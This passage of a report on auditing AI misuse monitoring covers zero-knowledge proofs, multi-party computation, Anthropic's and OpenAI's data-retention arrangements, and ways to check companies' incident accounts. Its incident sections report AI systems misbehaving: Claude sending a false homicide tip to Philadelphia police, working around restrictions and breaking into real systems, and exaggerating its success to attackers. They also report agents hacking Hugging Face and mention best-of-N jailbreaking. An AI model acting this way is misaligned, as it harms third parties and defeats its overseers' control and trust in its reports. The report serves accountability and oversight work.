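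*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such a proof works. The company first rewrites the classifier's calculations as equations in whole numbers, usually modulo a prime. Matrix multiplications become long sums of products, and more complicated functions become lookups in a table of valid inputs and outputs. The company then has to show that it knows a value for every intermediate step and that these values satisfy all the equations.

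Checking every equation would take the auditor at least as long as running the classifier, so many systems use a shortcut called sumcheck. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms needs only 30. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the company replies with a simple polynomial. If the company has lied about the sum, it has to send a wrong polynomial in some round to keep its answers consistent. A wrong polynomial of degree d can match the correct one at no more than d points, so an auditor who picks from 2¹²⁴ possible numbers has a negligible chance of landing on one of them.

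The company can also produce the proof without the auditor present by deriving each random number from a hash of the protocol messages so far. Sumcheck alone does not hide the data, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask the values the company sends.

### ZKAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that used these methods to audit small models. A company publishes commitments to its training data and its model's weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An outsider can then request a calculation on either, and the company returns the result with a proof.

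One audit tested whether a film recommender ranked an item lower than it should have. Estimating the item's rank to within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and estimating it to within 1 point cost $10.59. A more thorough audit of the recommender, which required training it twice, cost $8,456. Checking about 1,000 flower photographs for copyright violations cost $108. Verifying a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

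These prices showed that cryptographic audits could be affordable, though the models were far smaller than a modern language model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledged that ZKAudit could not protect against someone manipulating the training data. An audit of safety monitoring has a similar weakness, since a company could commit to a log that was false from the start.

### What proofs for language models cost now

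Proofs for language models have become much faster. Xia and colleagues collected the figures in the first three rows below. The last two rows come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which introduces a new system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The systems use different hardware and prove slightly different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Parameters in the model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
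|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One GPU | 2.6 |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | Ordinary server | 1.5 |
| DeepProve (2026) | 124 million | Ordinary server | 2.9 |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | One GPU | 44 |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One GPU | 111 |

Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove the processing of 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as the processing itself, and each proof costs 6.4 cents. If the example company's 100 million conversations averaged 2,000 tokens, proving that a classifier of this size had processed them all would cost about $3.1 million a month and occupy roughly 1,700 GPUs.

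The auditor could instead choose 500 conversations at random after the company had committed to its log and all the monitor's results. Proving the monitor's results for those 500 would cost about $16 and take one GPU just over six hours. If the company had falsified 1% of the results, the auditor would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. Like receipts, this method would almost certainly miss 200 false results among 100 million. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends a compatible approach, with full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand and sampling or enclaves for high-volume traffic.

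Sable isn't ready to prove anything about private conversations because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg warns that a batch reveals its prompts to everyone who verifies it, and that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to check that a reply came from the model the developer claims. Those users already know the prompt. In an audit, the conversation would also have to be hidden from the person checking the proof.

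By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the model's output. This is a serious limit for checking long answers, but one token could be enough for a classifier that answers only "flag" or "no flag". FlashProve's published speed is for windows of 1,024 tokens, and many conversations would not fit in one. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

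Both systems' proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. In Solberg's tests, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Two versions of a classifier with only two answers might agree more often, but they could still disagree about borderline conversations. The company would therefore have to run the whole-number version as its live monitor, because otherwise the proof would cover a monitor it had not used.

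*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by checking random pieces of the calculation that actually ran. At the default settings, however, a company could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Revealing some of the calculation reduces the computing time further. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree and reveals a few of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. But the revealed values include some of the model's weights and internal signals, which might expose something about the conversation.

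### A proven rule can still be a bad rule

Suppose the example company's classifier catches only 20% of serious misuse. The company could commit to that classifier, run it on every conversation and prove that it computed each result correctly. The auditor would know that the company had followed its rule, but not that the classifier had missed 8,000 of 10,000 cases. Estimating recall would still require samples and test conversations.

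A proof can make those tests more useful, though. A company might run a stricter classifier on accounts it suspects belong to an auditor. It can't easily do this if it has to prove that the same committed classifier handled both the test conversations and a random sample of ordinary ones. When the company updates its classifier, it should publish a new commitment, and the auditor should repeat the tests. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and would show an auditor whether earlier test results still apply.

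Proving that the company followed a simple rule takes less computation. For example, the company could show that it banned the accounts behind all 2,000 confirmed cases within 48 hours of confirmation, which only requires comparing timestamps. The proof would not show whether the reviewers judged the cases correctly, or whether a recorded ban stopped the person from using the service. The auditor could check the second point by trying to log in to a banned test account.

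### Computing on several organisations' data

Zero-knowledge proofs let one company prove facts about its own data. With secure multi-party computation, several organisations can calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose two AI companies have banned 412 and 305 accounts for fraud and want to publish only the total. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three servers. All the sums keep only the last three digits:

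| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company's shares | 700 | 150 | 562 | 412 |
| Second company's shares | 120 | 640 | 545 | 305 |
| Total on each server | 820 | 790 | 107 | 717 |

No server can work out either company's number from its own shares, but the three totals add up to the right answer. More complicated calculations, such as multiplying two hidden numbers, require the servers to exchange messages. If all three servers pooled their shares, they could recover the original numbers, so independent organisations should run the servers.

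Estonia used this method in 2015 to study why so many computing students dropped out. Of those who enrolled between 2006 and 2012, 43% had left by the end of 2012, and universities suspected that companies were hiring them too early. To find out, statisticians had to link education records with tax records, but privacy and tax-secrecy laws stood in the way. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the government divided more than 10 million tax records and 600,000 education records into shares. Two government computing centres and a software company, Cybernetica, each ran a server.

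The statisticians saw only grouped results. The data protection authority accepted the system after a long review, and the tax authority checked the code. Converting the hidden records into a form the statisticians could analyse took the most time.

The usual alternative was to group similar students and delete groups of fewer than three. Bogdanov (2015) reported that this would have excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students in a 2014 experiment. In a parallel study that used the older method, Bogdanov and colleagues lost 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group. Anspal, Kaska and Seppo (2017), in *Using k-anonymization for registry data*, found that the two methods gave substantially different estimates of how many students worked.

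In Boston, employers have used multi-party computation to measure pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls. *Secure multi-party computation for analytics deployed as a lightweight web application* describes the software, which is meant for organisations with little expertise and no special equipment. Employers first used it in 2015 and 2016. One early round covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. A later round covered 156,000 employees, or 14% of the area's workforce, according to the university's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*. Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for statewide pay data.

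Both projects show that multi-party computation works in practice, but neither had to guard against a participant with a strong motive to cheat. An employer in Boston could have entered false salaries, and the calculation would have kept them secret too. The Estonian system protected the records only if the three servers followed the agreed steps. In an audit, the companies should commit to their data beforehand, and the software should detect any server that cheats.

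Multi-party computation is also a poor way to run a large classifier on private conversations, and is better suited to counting and matching. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite an estimate that using it to train even a small image model, while guarding against cheating, could require 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees.

### Matching banned accounts

Someone banned by one AI company can move to another. Companies could find such people by exchanging lists of banned email addresses and phone numbers, but this would expose everyone on the lists. Exchanging hashes instead would offer little protection, because a computer could hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and look for matches. A salt wouldn't help, because both companies would need the same one to compare their lists.

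Multi-party computation could let the companies learn only which accounts matched, or only how many. Suppose another company has banned 3,000 accounts for serious misuse, and 90 of them belong to people who still have active, unflagged accounts at the example company. Those people may have behaved differently there, so the 90 are not necessarily missed cases. But the auditor would have a small group that the example company did not choose and in which misses are likely.

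The Estonian project is a useful precedent because it linked two databases, but it relied on a shortcut that would not work in an audit. The education ministry sent the students' identity numbers directly to the tax authority so that the authority would know whose records to include. If an AI company did the same with its banned users, it would reveal the list that the calculation was meant to hide.

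Even a secure match can reveal who has been banned if companies can put anything on their lists. A company could submit one real email address and hundreds of invented ones, and a single match would reveal that the other company had banned that person. Each company should therefore commit to its list before the comparison, and the auditor should check that the entries are real bans. The companies also shouldn't ban people automatically because of a match. Some bans are mistakes, as successful appeals show, and automatic bans could spread those mistakes to every participating company.

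## Monitoring when the company itself cannot read the content

The methods so far assume that the AI company keeps its users' conversations. It does not keep those of business customers with zero data retention contracts, so the log contains none of their text for an auditor to sample. OpenAI offers such contracts to approved API customers. It normally keeps other API customers' prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

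### Misuse spread over many conversations

With zero data retention, a monitor can check each exchange as it happens but can't compare it with one from last week, because that text no longer exists. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another about remote access or which security tools can detect it. A security researcher might ask either question, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

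Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Government spying and data extortion may also be visible only across many requests.

A company could keep classifier scores instead of text. Anthropic retains its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention. If a classifier marked 300 versions of one prompt as mildly suspicious, those results alone could expose the attempt. They would not help with Houze's example if both questions looked ordinary. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to what to retain and who should hold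 it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required customers using its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to let it keep their prompts and responses for 30 days. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows that it had finished an internal report in April on how a change in data retention could improve its safeguards. The rule did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Businesses could still have zero data retention with older models.

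By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open it through a controlled route, for example after it was flagged, and a log that they could not alter recorded every access. An auditor could compare that log with the flags and ask about any access that had no matching flag. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged content for up to two years.

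In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the requirement and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors set no such rule. It still called the requirement essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. Some work under laws that limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. If another company stores their data, they may also have to notify their own customers and update contracts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing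 so would have exposed its private questions.

Stored text can also be stolen, or a court can demand it. In the New York Times case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after it took effect. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from businesses. Under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the text of conversations can stay in the customer's cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay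 in your cloud* points out that the customer therefore has to provide staff to review them.

Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, so it did not have the stored text from them that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. By early December, Anthropic listed the new system among the arrangements it offers. Its documentation still allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years under any arrangement. An auditor should ask how that rule applies to text in a customer's own storage.

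### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its alternative on 19 August 2026, while Anthropic's rule was still in force. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and its later developer documentation describe how Private Safety Processing works:

1. Automated systems check each request by itself, as they already did for customers with zero data retention.
2. The system stores content so that it can compare requests later. With zero data retention, the content goes to storage that the customer controls. In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted records, which may include flagged content and a sample of requests.
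3. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
4. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI sees only its category and severity, such as a serious cyberattack.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose to share relevant content with OpenAI.

In the announcement, OpenAI said that customers would control the encryption keys and its staff would have no copies of them, even when OpenAI stored the records. But the monitoring software has to read the text to find patterns in it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes promising that employees can't see the data from promising that the company's systems can't. The documentation also allows human review of these records if the law requires it. An auditor should ask who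 could decrypt them in that case.

Child sexual abuse material is an exception to zero data retention. OpenAI scans images and files with a classifier when customers submit them. If the classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review so that it can meet its legal duty to report.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after notifying the customer in writing. It can move the customer to Private Retention or, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, to an arrangement called Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content. The gap between the two companies is therefore narrower than their announcements suggested:

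| Arrangement | Where the company's monitoring records are | Who can review flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
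| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

Sampling in Private Retention could weaken detection of projects split across several requests. Suppose an AI company kept a random 10% of the requests it hadn't flagged. If an attacker split a project into two harmless-looking requests from one account, the company would keep both only 1% of the time. If the company instead kept every request from a random 10% of accounts, it would have both 10% of the time. The auditor needs to know the sampling rate and whether the company samples requests or accounts.

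In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers, including Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and share a technical white paper in September. By late November, its developer documentation listed both versions, for customers that meet its requirements, and referred to the white paper and a setup guide.

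The August announcement covered only eligible business and API customers. ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans kept their existing data settings, and zero data retention had never applied to them.

OpenAI has since gone further, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. In November it began a pilot with a few businesses in which the model itself runs on isolated hardware, so that OpenAI cannot decrypt prompts and responses during processing. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. For example, someone has to check each new version of the monitor.

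### A monitor that both sides sign

A customer may accept that software reads its conversations but still worry about what the software looks for. At the start of September 2026, neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for what counts as a cyberattack or as unsafe. A monitor for cyberattacks could also search for political opinions or a competitor's plans, and the customer would have no technical way to find out.

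*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) proposes that, as with the "auditor in a box", both sides sign a plan and an open AI model in a secure enclave carries it out. Here the plan states what the monitor may look for in the customer's conversations, mainly so that the customer can verify those limits. If the company wants to look for anything else, both sides have to sign again. The abstract proposes this for customers with zero data retention and reports no tests.

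If a hospital signed a plan that covered only cyberattacks, the company could not use the monitor to find out which nurses were discussing a strike. This protection depends on the plan's wording, because a plan that allowed the company to look for "suspicious activity" would let it look for almost anything.

Requiring each customer's signature also slows the company down. If criminals invented a kind of fraud the plan didn't cover, the company would need every customer to sign again before it could look for that fraud. Honest customers might take weeks to agree, and a dishonest one could refuse. The company could make signing a condition of service, but then customers would have less say over what they accept.

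A dishonest customer would also know exactly what the monitor looks for, and could refine its messages on a private copy of the model until none of them were flagged. Because each plan has two parties, if an attacker split a project between accounts at two businesses, the company would need both customers' agreement to connect the parts.

### What an auditor can check

If the monitoring software runs in an enclave, an auditor can read its code and criteria and use remote attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that code. Without an enclave, the auditor has to rely more on the company's own records of which software it deployed.

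The auditor can check the claim about keys by looking at who has permission to use them. A customer's cloud account can keep its own access log, which the company shouldn't be able to edit. If a bank's log showed that someone had decrypted records while the monitor wasn't running, the company would have to explain why. The auditor would need the bank's permission to see the log but wouldn't need to read any conversations.

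Because OpenAI's system sends alerts to both OpenAI and the customer, an auditor can also compare their counts. Suppose the example company used a similar system. The auditor could ask ten customers how many alerts they received in a month. If they received 14 in total but the company's log listed only 12 for them, two would be missing from the log.

Test conversations can show whether the monitor connects separate requests. A business needs the company's approval for zero data retention, so an auditor can't open an anonymous account as easily as a consumer could. Instead, a customer such as a bank could let the auditor send the tests through its account, mixed with its ordinary traffic. The bank would also receive the full alerts, which would show the auditor what the monitor had recognised.

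The auditor could write 50 harmful projects and send each one twice, once in a single conversation and once split across several. If the monitor flagged 45 of the unsplit projects but only 15 of the split ones, it would be much worse at detecting split projects, which is the task the companies say they need stored text for. The auditor should also vary the time between the parts. If the monitor's window is 30 days and an attacker sends one part every 20 days, the monitor will never have more than two parts to compare.

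When the customer stores the records, someone who controls them may be able to delete the most incriminating ones before the monitor compares them. The company could guard against this by keeping a commitment to each record and checking that the record is still there and unchanged. The auditor could test this safeguard by asking the bank to delete a few test conversations and seeing whether the company notices.

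These tests can't show whether a real alert was correct. Someone has to read the conversation to determine that, and the customer decides whether to share it. Suppose customers share the conversations behind 60 of the 100 alerts and refuse for the other 40, and the auditor judges six of the 60 to be misuse. Precision, the share of alerts that are misuse, could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 40 are misuse, to 46%, if all of them are.

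A customer's refusal to show an auditor a conversation isn't evidence of guilt, because a law firm, for example, may have no right to share its clients' documents. The customer's staff could instead read the conversation and report only whether the alert was correct. This might work well when someone uses a stolen password or an employee misuses the account, since the customer wants to catch those too. It would fail if the customer were a front for criminals, because its staff would call every alert a false alarm.

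As with banned consumers, appeals here are not a representative sample. Customers with an innocent explanation have more reason to share their conversations, so a review of appeals would make the monitor look less precise than it is.

Recall is even harder to measure because the unflagged conversations are also in the customers' storage, if they were kept at all. Customers could agree to let the auditor run a classifier over their records in an enclave. But those who agreed would probably be those with the least to hide, so a low rate of missed cases among them would be weak evidence about the rest.

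If a company suspects a customer, it can demand more access from then on. OpenAI's Safety Retention would let its staff read flagged content, but OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. A customer planning an attack could then stop using the model before anyone read the content.

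## Checking a company's account of a single incident

Suppose the example company announces that in March it found one account planning an attack on a railway bridge, banned it and called the police within two hours. Sampling can't test this claim, because a random sample of 100,000 conversations would have a one in 1,000 chance of including the right one. A noisy count wouldn't help either, because the public wants to know about the planned attack on the bridge and how quickly the company called the police. If the company removed those details, auditors would have nothing to check.

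An audit of a single incident also can't protect the user's identity by grouping them with many others. If the police charge someone, the public will know whose conversation it was, and anything an auditor publishes about the conversation will be about that person.

The auditor can split the announcement into parts, because different people hold the evidence for each:

| Part of the claim | The example company's version | Who else might have evidence |
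|---|---|---|
| What happened | Someone planned to attack a bridge | Police who searched the suspect's phone |
| Who did it | One person acting alone | Police, the suspect's internet provider |
| How big it was | One account and one target | Other AI companies, the railway |
| When the company knew | The monitor flagged the account at 9:10 | Usually nobody |
| What the company did | It banned the account and called the police at 11:00 | The police, who log their calls |

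The police could confirm the call at 11:00, but their records would not show whether the monitor had flagged the account three days earlier.

### Espionage through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The company says a Chinese state-sponsored group carried it out with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating. It banned the accounts, informed the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

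Readers could check almost none of this. The report names no victim and gives no evidence that the group worked for China. It also contains no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or the fingerprints of their files. Security researchers criticised this omission because defenders use indicators to search their own systems for the same attacker. Anthropic shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and some affected organisations, so these recipients may have been able to check parts of the account.

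A matching file fingerprint would prove little in this case, because the attackers relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. The times of commands would be better evidence. Suppose Claude sent 500 commands to one victim's server, and the victim's log showed 500 commands arriving in the same pattern, each about a second later. An auditor could rule out coincidence by comparing the two lists of times, without reading a conversation.

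Another reason an auditor would need the victims' records is that counting break-ins from the conversations alone would give too high a number. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its success to the attackers, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

The report's best-known figure, that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, is harder to confirm. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. If the attackers also worked by hand or used another company's model, that work would not appear in Anthropic's log, and Claude's true share would be lower.

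### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account.

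This case would count as a success in a table of recall, because the monitor flagged the account. No statistic about the monitor could settle the dispute, which is about what OpenAI decided after the flag.

Outsiders could confirm some of the dates. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, according to the RCMP, OpenAI contacted them after the attack. OpenAI described this contact as proactive. Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* adds the provincial government's version. Officials met with OpenAI the day after the shooting, at a previously arranged meeting, and the company did not mention its concerns about the account. The next day, it asked them for the RCMP's contact details. Both versions can be true, but someone who read only OpenAI's would not have learned about the meeting.

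OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it discovered the attacker's second account only after the police named her, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, writes that she used "various accounts" after the ban. The police are examining her devices, and an auditor could compare the accounts they find there with OpenAI's list.

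Nobody can judge the decision itself without reading the conversations from June. OpenAI's threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". CIPPIC describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence, which could mean a plan or a story. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case, repeats press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police. If so, OpenAI's files should record a disagreement that its public summary left out. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

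Anyone who read the file now would know that the user later killed people, so the danger would probably look more obvious than it did in June. An auditor could reduce this bias by removing the names and mixing the file with 20 others that OpenAI considered referring to the police at around the same time. Reviewers would then apply the old threshold to all 21 files without being told which was the killer's, although they might recognise such a famous case.

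The auditors could also apply OpenAI's new rules, because the company told the minister that it would have informed the police under those rules. If the new rules sent this file to the police along with 15 of the other 20, readers would learn that rules strict enough to report this user would also report many others. OpenAI says it tries not to over-enforce, partly because officers arriving at a user's home can be distressing.

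### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) covers two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI had banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises the findings. In one campaign, Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. In the other, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

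An influence campaign has to reach the public, so much of the evidence is outside the company. Anyone can look up the Social Research Center, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events for anti-Ukrainian propaganda. A school that received an invitation from a fake official may still have the email.

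The Iranian half is harder to check because OpenAI did not name the outlets. In August, by contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) named the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI could give an auditor the names in confidence, and the auditor could ask the outlets' editors for the emails in which the invented journalists offered their articles.

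An auditor should be especially careful about the scale of the Russian campaign. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and they had a reason to exaggerate in those reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that outside researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, had shown that evidence behind one of the company's earlier impact ratings was probably fictional. The auditor should therefore separate the effects that outsiders recorded, such as official denials, from those that only the operators described.

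OpenAI suggested that the Russian campaign had links to an organisation known as La Compania, but did not attribute it to a specific group. Other AI companies may have seen activity by the same people. In October 2025, OpenAI said a detailed report from Anthropic had helped it connect an influence operation on Anthropic's service to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Logs from two companies are better evidence than logs from one, provided that neither company simply repeats the other's conclusion.

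### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several ways Claude acted wrongly on real websites, such as submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data. These cases came from the company's tests and internal work, so no customers' conversations needed protecting. Anthropic still withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail than it otherwise would have.

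The Philadelphia police confirmed one case themselves. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on their website to claim that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip's wording from Anthropic's report, so the police could also compare that wording with the tip in their records.

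The police records show when the tip arrived and what happened to it. They can't show that Claude wrote it or what instructions Claude had. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Anthropic said this was a test.

Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable. An auditor would need Anthropic's internal records to know whether its staff first noticed the tip in early October, which would mean its monitoring was slow, or in August, which would mean its reporting was slow.

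Anthropic also states that all the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. One confirmed case is weak evidence for this, because the other organisations are unnamed. The fact that those organisations haven't spoken up is also weak evidence, since victims often don't notice such incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes earlier tests in which Claude broke into three real organisations' systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had detected anything.

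### Asking victims and partners

In the Philadelphia case, the police could search their own records because Anthropic had told them what to look for. Giving witnesses these details is efficient, but it encourages them to agree with the company's account. An auditor should contact witnesses directly and, where possible, ask for their version before revealing the company's. For example, the auditor could ask the police for every call they received from the example company in March, instead of asking whether it called about a bridge at 11:00.

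Many victims will not want publicity, especially after a break-in. The auditor can protect them by publishing only how many confirmed the company's account, such as four out of five. A victim may not confirm it because it has deleted its logs or doesn't want to admit that anyone got in, so a missing confirmation doesn't prove that the company lied.

A company can also share technical indicators privately with a small group. In one of the July incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. PyPI's own security systems removed it, and Anthropic later gave PyPI the relevant indicators, so the registry could compare Anthropic's account with its own records. Private sharing also avoids warning an attacker which addresses to abandon, but the public then has to trust the recipients.

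### Reading one case file

To establish when the company knew, the auditor has to use the company's case file. This should contain the flag, the reviewers' notes, the arguments for and against calling the police, and the final decision, each timestamped. A company could rewrite the file after a scandal, so it should make a cryptographic commitment to each entry on the day the entry is written.

The auditor doesn't need to publish the file or even take a copy. A cleared reviewer, meaning someone who has passed a background check and accepted a duty of confidentiality, can read it on the company's premises and answer questions that both sides agreed beforehand. For the railway bridge, they might be:

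1. Do the conversations describe a plan to attack a bridge?
2. When did the monitor first flag the account, and when did a person first read it?
3. When did the company ban the account and call the police?
4. Did any employee recommend a different decision?
5. Does anything in the file contradict the public announcement?

The answers would reveal little about the user beyond what the company had already announced. The last question is necessary because a company can choose true details that give a false impression. But the reviewer sees everything and might be careless or wrong. A second reviewer who answers separately would help catch mistakes, but one more person would then see the conversations.

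OpenAI allowed a review of this kind after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. An audit of a misuse case could include the same statement to inform readers about redactions without revealing what they covered.

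The review also had limits that an auditor should try to avoid. OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The example company could use a similar limit to keep a reviewer from seeing a flag it had ignored in February. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that the reviewers had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. One reader added that OpenAI had twice let the reviewers return for more information when their original access wasn't enough.

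METR has since said that such investigators need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In a misuse case, the interviews may matter most. If a dozen employees discussed a user's account and the file contains notes from only three, the reviewer should talk to the other nine.

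### When the user agrees

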